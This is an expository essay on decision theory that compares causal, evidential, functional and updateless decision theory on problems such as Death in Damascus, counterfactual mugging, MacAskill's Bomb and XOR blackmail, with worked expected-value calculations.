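One of Neal's examples suggests a motive. Suppose half of the people who face Newcomb's problem take one box with 80% probability, and the other half with 20% probability. A predictor who can tell the groups apart and forecasts each person's likelier choice is right 80% of the time. But someone in the first group can be sure that the opaque box is full, and a fifth of the time she also takes the extra $1,000. She averages $1,000,200, more than an agent who always takes one box can get. FDT recommends this option if it is available. Under Nozick's rule, she would find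 the opaque box empty, so an FDT agent goes back to always taking one box.

Scott Aaronson (2013) proposed a gentler rule. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box with probability *p*, she fills the opaque box with probability *p*. An FDT agent then expects *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is highest when *p* is 1, while a CDT agent sets *p* to 0. Both choose as they do in the original problem, and neither has a reason to randomise.

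Death, too, could penalize an agent for buying the coin. An FDT agent would still buy it as long as the penalty was less than $499. It would not matter to her whether Death imposed the penalty after foreseeing the purchase or after seeing it, since both depend on her decision function. If the penalty were higher, she would not buy the coin and would go to either city. The value of an unpredictable event therefore depends on how the predictor treats agents who use one.

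### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation in the University of Pittsburgh's archive, accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but doubts that the problem is coherent. At the deliberational equilibrium, the agent has no reason to prefer either city, so something arbitrary must break the tie. If Death cannot foresee the tie-break, it already works as a free coin toss, and the agent is right not to buy another. The problem therefore requires Death to foresee a tie-break that the agent herself cannot foresee.

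Lu considers two ways Death might do this. He could extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never met Death before, so the record contains nothing comparable. He could simulate her deliberation, but Lu argues that the simulation would only reach the same equilibrium and stop there. This second argument is weak because, if a deterministic process in her brain breaks the tie, a complete simulation will include that process, just as a predictor could add up the digits of her phone number. Lu's objection is sound for an agent with access to real randomness, but it does not show that every CDT agent has such access.

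Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that the agent should buy the coin, using two cases about penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. She should obviously use it, and CDT implies this too, because the gadget spoils the information the goalkeeper is about to use. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side as soon as she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now only give her a scar, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

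But Lu stipulates that the second goalkeeper has the same 99% record. If that record holds for this kick, the kicker has a 1% chance of scoring without the gadget and a 50% chance with it. The gadget seems pointless mainly because it is hard to believe that anyone could maintain that record with his eyes shut.

Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death can predict the tie-break, but blames the situation they face. This defence is more convincing in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Here, Death is waiting in one of two cities for buyers and non-buyers alike, and both can buy the coin.

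Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more careful defence in *Dicing with death* (2017), a blog post named after Ahmed's paper. He distinguishes four cases by what Death can predict. The table shows his results when survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. "Indecision" means that a CDT agent remains torn between the cities until something breaks the tie.

| What Death can predict | Average for CDT, by indecision | Average for EDT |
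|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in two cases and EDT in one. The EDT agent does worse in those two cases only because staying undecided is not one of her options. If it were, she would choose it, since undecided people survive half the time. In the third case, Ahmed's problem, the CDT agent has no such remedy.

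Schwarz then questions whether CDT recommends indecision in the third case, since neither indecision nor any decision is stable there. An agent who is undecided between the cities knows that Death will find her, so staying undecided has no value to her and any definite option looks better. If she becomes certain that she will toss the coin, going straight to a city looks better because it saves her the price of the coin.

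He admits that this is awkward but thinks it has some appeal. To show why, he changes the example so that tossing the coin means losing both arms. An agent who is sure she will toss it believes that Death has picked a city without knowing where she will go. She could then skip the toss, walk to Aleppo with a fair chance of survival, and keep her arms. So even tossing the coin does not look clearly rational from her point of view.

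Schwarz suggests that CDT may not recommend any option here, or may need a further rule for ranking unstable states of mind. If the agent ranks them by how well she can expect to do in each, deciding to toss the coin comes out best. This agrees with FDT, but the ranking takes into account the link between her state of mind and Death's location, which she must ignore under CDT when she compares the cities directly.

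### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein concede that some version of CDT might buy the coin, so they designed another problem that every standard version is meant to get wrong. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death again predicts where she will be, and surviving is again worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. After the $1,001 fee, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

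| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent compares the figures within each column, because she holds Death's location fixed. Both cities beat Olympus in every column, so she goes to one of them, dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent compares only the three outcomes in which Death is where she is. These are worth $0, $0 and $500, so she climbs Olympus. An EDT agent also climbs.

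Death needs to be a more accurate predictor here than in the coin problem. If Death's accuracy is *r* wherever the agent goes, a city is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000 and Olympus is worth *r* × $500 − (1 − *r*) × $1, so an FDT agent climbs only if *r* is above about 66.7%.

No change to how a CDT agent deliberates will help, because she ranks Olympus below both cities whatever she believes about Death. Soares and Levinstein know of one possible exception, Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT, but it is so unusual that it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

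Olympus is a counterexample to more versions of CDT than the coin problem is, but it may convince fewer causal decision theorists. Climbing is dominated in the same way as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers can reject it for the same reason. In the coin problem, neither city beats the coin in every situation, so a two-boxer can want to buy the coin without giving up the principle that led her to take both boxes.

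### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

Someone might set up one of these problems to make money, though nobody has a reason to set up the versions that involve death. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is 75% accurate, and he has no way to randomise his choice that she cannot predict.

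Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3. He pays $1 for an expected $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average. An FDT agent sees that whichever box he chose, she would probably have forecast that choice, so he buys neither. An EDT agent also declines.

A CDT agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed. At least one box has money in it whatever the seller predicted, so his probabilities for the two boxes being full must add up to at least 1. He must therefore think one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least $0.50 and buys it. In an online discussion, *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, one participant asked why he does not use the 25% figure. That figure is conditional on his buying the box, so CDT ignores it until he has paid, after which he accepts it and regrets buying.

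If the seller is good at recognising people who decline, she has probably put $3 in both boxes. An FDT agent who knows this still declines, passing up what looks like a $2 profit. A causal decision theorist can fairly point out that this resembles leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, though, the people who try to collect the extra money end up with less than they started with.

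Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, even though he could refuse both offers and lose nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

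### Can the seller predict him?

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, because she can adjust the prize. This answers a causal decision theorist who might object that nobody could predict a CDT buyer well enough. With an accuracy of 55%, for example, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would value one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would be worth only about $0.95 on average. They note that people are predictable even in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

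Neal uses a related problem of Ahmed's to give a reason to doubt that ordinary methods would work on CDT agents. The agent first takes one box or two. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box, and the transparent box is empty. She then has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

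If she uses CDT to choose a plan for both stages, she is left with two options, taking one box or taking both, and in either case she bets that the forecast was wrong. As soon as she leans towards one option, the other looks better. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. Small distractions affect when she presses it, so her final choice is effectively random. He concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict her choice. In that case she might be the simulation herself, and CDT recommends taking one box and betting that the forecast was right, which pays about $125.

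The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem wavers in a similar way, so Neal's argument may apply to a buyer who keeps reconsidering until the last moment. It does not apply to one who follows a fixed rule, such as picking the first box alphabetically when he is indifferent, because CDT allows such rules and anyone who knows the rule can predict his choice.

A buyer with an unpredictable coin can pick a box at random, which gives him at least a 50% chance of finding $3 and an average profit of at least $0.50. But the seller can change her rules so that she watches him and empties the boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose money, so under CDT he should not randomise. He then goes back to choosing a box in a way she can predict.

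### Changing causal decision theory

Some defenders of CDT might say that these problems are outside its scope. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this to satisfy few decision theorists, because the problems are so similar to Newcomb's problem, which philosophers use to distinguish CDT from its rivals. Others might accept the loss and argue that agents often have good reasons to see things differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box before the prediction, while she can still influence it, but not afterward. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no influence over it on Monday that she could lose by Tuesday.

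Another option is to revise CDT. One proposal is that an agent should choose only acts that still look best once she knows she will choose them. In this problem, no act passes that test unless she can randomise. A second proposal is that she should choose a plan on Monday and stick to it. She would then avoid the $0.20 fee, but she would still buy a box when there is only one decision to make.

A more promising revision drops the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He considers a range of probabilities, including some on which the first box is probably empty and others on which the second is, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range. He then buys neither box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same rule can handle Ahmed's coin. If the agent's range includes both certainty that Death is in Damascus and certainty that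 he is in Aleppo, each city is worth $0 at worst, while the coin is worth $499 either way. She buys the coin but will not climb Olympus, which is worth −$1 at worst.

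## Choosing a policy before seeing the prediction

In Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the agent chooses after learning what the prediction led to. She is stranded in the desert and will die without help, and she counts dying as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safely in the city, she must decide whether to pay.

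A CDT agent keeps the money, because the rescue is over and paying can only cost her $1,000. An EDT agent keeps it too. She already knows she is in the city, so learning that she had paid would only tell her that she had lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both agents can foresee this while still in the desert. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them there.

### Seeing both boxes full

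Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind if it sees both boxes full. When both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, so the predictor hardly ever fills the second box for them.

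An FDT agent's graph of this problem has two function nodes. F(full) is what her decision function outputs if she sees a full box, and F(empty) is what it outputs if she sees an empty one. The forecast depends on F(full). It determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two nodes controls her act. On seeing a full box she varies F(full) and leaves F(empty) alone. Let *q* be the chance that she would take both boxes if the second were empty, and let the predictor be 99% accurate as before:

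- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The terms with *q* cover the cases in which she finds the second box empty. The correct value of *q* is 1, because the forecast concerns only what she does with a full box, so she gains nothing by leaving $1,000 beside an empty one. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing is also worth more for every other value of *q*, so she leaves the $1,000 behind when the second box is full.

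The second line is strange because she evaluates two-boxing mainly by a scenario in which the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. She still believes it is full, and uses the scenario only as a hypothetical for comparing her options.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this advice "insane". He argues that an agent does better by following CDT, whether she sees a million or nothing in the second box. He is right about the full box, where the CDT agent leaves with an extra $1,000. He is wrong about the empty box in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, because an FDT agent also takes both boxes when the second is empty. The remaining disagreement is about whether to compare only people who see a full box or everyone who enters the experiment. Across everyone who enters, one-boxers average $990,010 and two-boxers $11,000.

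Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone who would pay the driver should also take one box here. The rescue corresponds to the full box, and the fare to the $1,000 left behind. They suspect people judge the cases differently because the hitchhiker problem makes death vivid and adds a moral debt to the driver. They also observe that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before entering the room, since seeing a full box would lead her to take both boxes. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to harm her.

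### Ranking policies by the prior

Updateless decision theory turns this way of reasoning into a general rule. The agent ranks each policy π by its expected utility under her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything in the problem:

EU(π) = Σ P(E | π) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every complete history *E* that the world might have. She finds the policy π* with the highest value. When she observes *x*, she performs π*(x), the act that this policy assigns to *x*. The observation selects an entry in the policy without changing how she ranked the policies. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes, an algorithm that remembers its best policy never needs to calculate expected utility again.

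An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because her policy can specify a different action for each observation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores her answer. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises her probabilities after each draw, would state the same figures.

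The philosopher William MacAskill missed this feature in one of his objections. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone whose prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus. She has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that maximising expected utility by the prior would make her choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like, and that under this policy she now takes hummus.

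In ordinary problems the two methods agree for a simple reason. Suppose that a policy has no influence on what the agent observes, and that her payoff after observing *x* depends only on what she does after observing *x*. Then

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × EU(π(x) | x),

where the sum now runs over observations. Each observation contributes its own term, so the agent can optimise the terms one at a time, exactly as she would by updating on *x* and choosing the best act.

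A predictor can break either assumption. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's policy affects which box she is likely to see. In other problems, her payoff after one observation depends on what she would have done after a different one. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, uses the second kind of problem to distinguish UDT from a version of TDT that updates. One can claim that the updating version does well when payoffs depend on how the agent responds to what she actually observes, and that UDT also does well when they depend on how she would have responded to something else.

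### Dai's first version and UDT 1.1

The agent in Dai's first version already chose without updating on her input, but she chose an output only for that input. She used what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, including what she would do on other inputs. Dai left how this subroutine would work as an open problem.

He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy, but he later found a counterexample. A predictor copies the agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 wants to choose whatever copy 2 does not, but copy 2 reasons the same way from the same information. If both break the tie by taking the first letter of the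 alphabet, both choose A and get nothing.

An agent using the revised theory, UDT 1.1, compares the four possible policies. Two of them, "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and the reverse, earn each copy $10. The copies run the same calculation, so any fixed rule for breaking ties leads them to the same policy, and each takes the action that policy assigns to it. An agent using the first version could also succeed if her mathematical intuition happened to predict that copy 2 would choose B, but the theory would give her no reason to expect that.

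The first version can also lead an agent to an inferior choice. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her either $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. If an agent using the first version expects that she would have chosen $10 in the other case, she will choose $10 in this one too. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the policies directly and chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands.

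Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. Their paper uses the simpler version that chooses acts because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker problem, an agent who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent who is asked to pay has gained nothing from being that kind of person. A predictor, called Omega on LessWrong, tosses a fair coin. The agent knows that Omega is honest and predicts her accurately. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

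| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays, while CDT and EDT agents refuse because they know the coin has landed tails and paying will bring them nothing. Nesov set up the problem to rule out the usual reasons for paying. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so she had no chance to commit herself. She will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so she can't reason that it landed heads in many parallel worlds and made her rich there.

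The coin flip is independent of the UDT agent's policy, so she gives heads a probability of 50% whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Omega's forecast does depend on her policy, because Omega bases it on how she would respond to the request for money. Dai modeled the problem as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. One branch runs the agent's algorithm on the request, and the other runs Omega's forecast of what that algorithm would do with the same request. The agent's output affects what happens in both branches but not which branch the coin selects.

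If the $10,000 did not depend on a forecast of the agent, a UDT agent would keep her $100. Suppose that on heads Omega rewarded everyone born on an odd-numbered day. Paying on tails would then cost her $50 on average and gain her nothing, whatever her birthday. The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, however. If Omega is right with probability *r* about both payers and refusers, paying is the better policy when

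r × $10,000 − $100 > (1 − r) × $10,000,

which is true when *r* is above 50.5%.

CDT and EDT agents would both have committed to paying if they had heard about the game early enough. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent commits only while she can still influence the forecast, whereas an EDT agent will commit at any time before she sees the coin, because her commitment is evidence that Omega expects her to pay. Economists call such agents dynamically inconsistent, since they would choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes. A UDT agent does not need to commit. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains this by describing two universes with equal weight, both affected by the agent's decision, so that finding out which one she is in doesn't change what she should do.

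Some people who would like the $4,950 still find it absurd to hand over $100 for nothing. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) offers them another description, in which the agent pays out of something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory. This description is less natural for Nesov's problem than for the hitchhiker's, because in Nesov's problem the past self had never heard of Omega and made no plan for the present self to honour.

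An early comment on Nesov's post raised a different difficulty, a second being called No-mega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent has a prior probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only when *p* is below about 33%.

No-mega still matters to a UDT agent after Omega has appeared, because No-mega rewards a disposition to refuse Omega even in worlds where Omega never appears. She has to rely on her prior estimate of how common the two beings are. The question doesn't arise in Nesov's problem, which includes only Omega, but outside a thought experiment a UDT agent would need such estimates for every predictor who might take an interest in her.

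### Bomb

MacAskill designed his best-known objection, Bomb, to make ignoring an observation as harmful as possible. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any later forecast.

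CDT and EDT agents pay $100 to take Right. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her decision function had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would have been no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should take the act with the highest utility. The agent here can see the bomb, so she is certain of both.

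Judged by the prior, the better policy depends on how bad it is to burn to death. Let *D* be that harm in dollars, and assume that the simulation also sees a bomb. If the agent's policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, the predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so she pays nothing. She burns in one case in 10²⁴, so her expected loss is *D*/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she almost always loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy if *D* is below about $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Even under UDT, an agent who thinks burning to death is worse than that should take Right.

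The threshold is roughly $100 divided by the error rate. It is about $100 million at one error in a million, but about $100,000 at one in a thousand, where an agent who valued her life at $10 million would take Right. FDT recommends taking the bomb only when the predictor is so accurate that an agent who follows the recommendation has almost no chance of seeing one.

Demski's reply to MacAskill starts from this improbability. The description of Bomb includes an error rate, which implies a probability distribution over what might have happened, and FDT's answer is optimal under that distribution. He compares an agent who regrets her policy on seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was unwise. He adds that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents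 by how well they do under that whole procedure. If MacAskill had specified only a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, an FDT agent would have paid the fee.

MacAskill is not persuaded that an agent should be judged by how well she does in possible worlds other than her own. He can also accept part of Demski's case, since he grants that in Parfit's hitchhiker the best kind of person to be is one who pays, though he holds that the act of paying is wrong. The gambler comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gambler can no longer withdraw her bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box.

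Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward consequences. If the driver in the desert is infallible, the principle forbids the hitchhiker to pay once she reaches the city, so she never gets there. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI, described a milder case. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She receives $2 if she wins and owes $1 if she loses, but she may back out after losing. The predictor pays her for a win only if he expects that she would have paid for a loss. An agent who pays when she loses gains $0.50 on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever she loses, so the predictor never pays her.

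Another commenter suspected that MacAskill's example is persuasive largely because the bomb is horrifying, and people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. Left is then the better policy whenever the error rate is below about 9%. This version tests the same principle, but choosing to pay a visible $1,000 fine to avoid a $100 fee seems merely odd, and much less outrageous than choosing to burn to death.

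### What the simulation sees

Dai thinks that a version of MacAskill's argument does succeed, at least for human beings. He first points out that MacAskill never specifies what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, and the predictor will expect Left. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. Her choice on seeing the bomb doesn't affect the prediction, because the predictor never simulated that situation. UDT therefore recommends taking Right, as common sense does.

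If the simulation sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she is selfish in what Dai calls an indexical way, caring only about whichever individual she is. She reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will burn her. So she should take Right.

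UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness. Its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, which don't specify which of two identical agents is "me". A UDT agent therefore treats her copies' interests as her own. As the simulation, she takes Left so that the real person will save $100, and as the real person she has to do the same. Dai sees this as a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly have indexically selfish values. He thinks it matters less for designing an AI, since there seems to be no reason to give an AI such values.

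In the discussion that followed, another participant objected that even an indexically selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed but imagined her answering that she had made no such commitment, and he admitted that he did not know how to reply. The participant then proposed a utility function that counts only the copies who have made no commitment and have seen the bomb, which makes a UDT agent take Right. Dai accepted this but said that the person would no longer be indexically selfish, but selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. So the verdict on Bomb depends on what the predictor simulated and what the agent cares about, and MacAskill's description specifies neither.

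### Schwarz's procreation case

Schwarz's objection replaces the predictor with an ancestor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows will make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and enjoys a much better life.

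The son's existence corresponds to the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem. He can see that his father had a child, just as the other agent can see the million, and neither agent treats what he sees as settled when he compares his options. Unlike the Newcomb problem, this case involves no prediction. The son's choice matches his father's because both men run the same decision function.

Suppose that a childless life is worth $1,000,000 to him, a life with children is worth $100,000, and never existing is worth $0. Suppose also that his father's choice matches his own with 99% probability. Under the prior, having children has an expected value of 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and remaining childless has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The CDT agent, who already exists, gets $1,000,000 by remaining childless.

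A defender of FDT can reply that the two men face different problems. Both fathers follow FDT, so the FDT agent's choice and his father's depend on the same function, while for the CDT agent, his father's choice is an independent event. A fairer comparison would give each man a father who used the same decision theory as his son. The CDT agent's father would then usually have remained childless, and the CDT agent would average $10,000, compared with $99,000 for the FDT agent.

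This reply shows that Schwarz's case does not compare the theories on equal terms, but the advice is still odd. The man making the decision already exists, and it is unclear why he should accept decades of misery because of a possibility that has not come about. He has a reason to do so only if his wish to exist extends to worlds where he was never born. Someone who cared only about how well his life goes, given that he has one, could remain childless without giving up policy selection.

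### Optimal in advance, not at every step

Demski's claim that UDT is optimal has a precise meaning for single-player games in extensive form. Such a game is drawn as a tree, where chance determines what happens at some branching points, or nodes, and the player chooses at others. If the player can't tell two of her nodes apart, they belong to the same information set, and her policy must assign the same act to both. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff. A policy fixes the probability of each path, and the updateless policy is by definition the one with the highest expected payoff from the start of the game.

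This framework can represent a predictor that simulates the agent without adding a second player. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss comes first, and the agent's policy doesn't affect its odds. On tails, the real agent reaches a node where Omega asks her for $100. On heads, a simulated agent gets the same request at another node, and her answer determines whether the real agent receives $10,000. The two nodes share an information set, so a policy of paying means paying at both.

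In a one-player game without such duplicates, where the player forgets nothing, the best policy from the start is also best at every node she might reach. This no longer holds when the player is simulated. If she treats the real node as the start of a new game, she can either lose $100 or lose nothing, so she refuses to pay. Under the updateless policy she pays, losing $100 at that node but gaining an average of $4,950 over the whole tree. In Bomb, she gives up her life at one node under this policy to save $100 almost everywhere else. Demski describes UDT in this setting as the result of dropping the requirement that a policy be optimal at each later stage.

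The optimality result needs no logical counterfactuals, because the tree already specifies where the agent's choice appears. Such a tree can't represent a problem that rewards an agent for following a particular theory, because the tree's payoffs depend only on the moves. The result doesn't help someone who, like MacAskill, rejects the prior as the standard. Demski also acknowledges that it doesn't extend to games with several players or to agents who are uncertain about logic and mathematics.

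## Blackmail letters that depend on a prediction, on an outside fact or on neither

An agent receives a letter asking for $1,000 and has reason to fear losing $1,000,000. If she follows FDT, whether she pays depends on why she received the letter and whether her decision function affects the loss.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem now known as XOR blackmail as a counterexample to EDT. "XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two". In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what the agent would do if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay the predictor $1,000 in response, or there are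 termites and the agent will not pay. The predictor explains this rule in the letter.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. The agent's policy then affects when the letter comes, but not how often she has termites:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

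An EDT agent who has read the letter does not use these averages, because given the letter she is certain to have no termites if she pays and certain to have them if she refuses. She compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. Termites and willingness to pay are unrelated in the population at large but correlated among people who hold the letter, because the predictor chose them by looking at both.

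A defender of EDT can point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who refuse. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, the reply is to compare everyone who faces the predictor, and by that measure payers are $990 worse off on average.

The tickle defence does not stop an EDT agent from paying. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly, and even if she knows that she is going to pay. The predictor does not have to be infallible either. If the predictor's forecasts are 99% accurate, an EDT agent holding the letter puts the chance of termites at 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. She pays whenever the accuracy is above roughly 51.3%.

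CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent treats the letter and the termites as fixed. Paying doesn't change the probability she gives to termites after reading the letter, and it costs her $1,000. An FDT agent varies F(letter), the output of her decision function on receiving the letter. The forecast depends on F(letter), so the chance of getting the letter changes, but the chance of termites stays at 1%. She compares an expected loss of $10,990 if she pays with $10,000 if she refuses, and she refuses however accurate the predictor is.

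CDT and FDT agents who have termites and refuse to pay give different answers when asked what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, but the termites would still have been there.

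An EDT agent would also refuse if she chose her policy before the letter came. At that point, her willingness to pay is no evidence about her house, so she puts the chance of termites at 1% under either policy and would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes the more general claim that EDT works well for agents who act as they would have committed themselves to act. XOR blackmail is therefore a strong objection to EDT agents who update on the letter before choosing, but it does not show that an agent needs FDT's graph, since an updateless version of EDT also refuses.

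The original version of the problem, by Soares and Fallenstein, involved larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code asks for $100 million under the same rule. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

### A threat made only to people who will pay

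In a second problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer would cause the harm herself, whereas the predictor in XOR blackmail has no power over the termites. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Starting it automatically sends the agent a letter.

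CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and threatens them. An FDT agent receives the letter and loses $1,000 if she sets F(letter) to "pay", but loses nothing if she sets it to "refuse", because the blackmailer then never starts the program. She therefore sets it to "refuse", and if the forecast is perfect, she never receives the letter.

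An imperfect blackmailer will sometimes threaten a person who refuses. Let *e* be the chance that she wrongly expects such a person to pay. Refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while an agent who pays always loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy when

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000,

which is true when *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which refusing costs $900 and an FDT agent refuses. They say that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They must have meant 0.11%, at which it costs $1,100.

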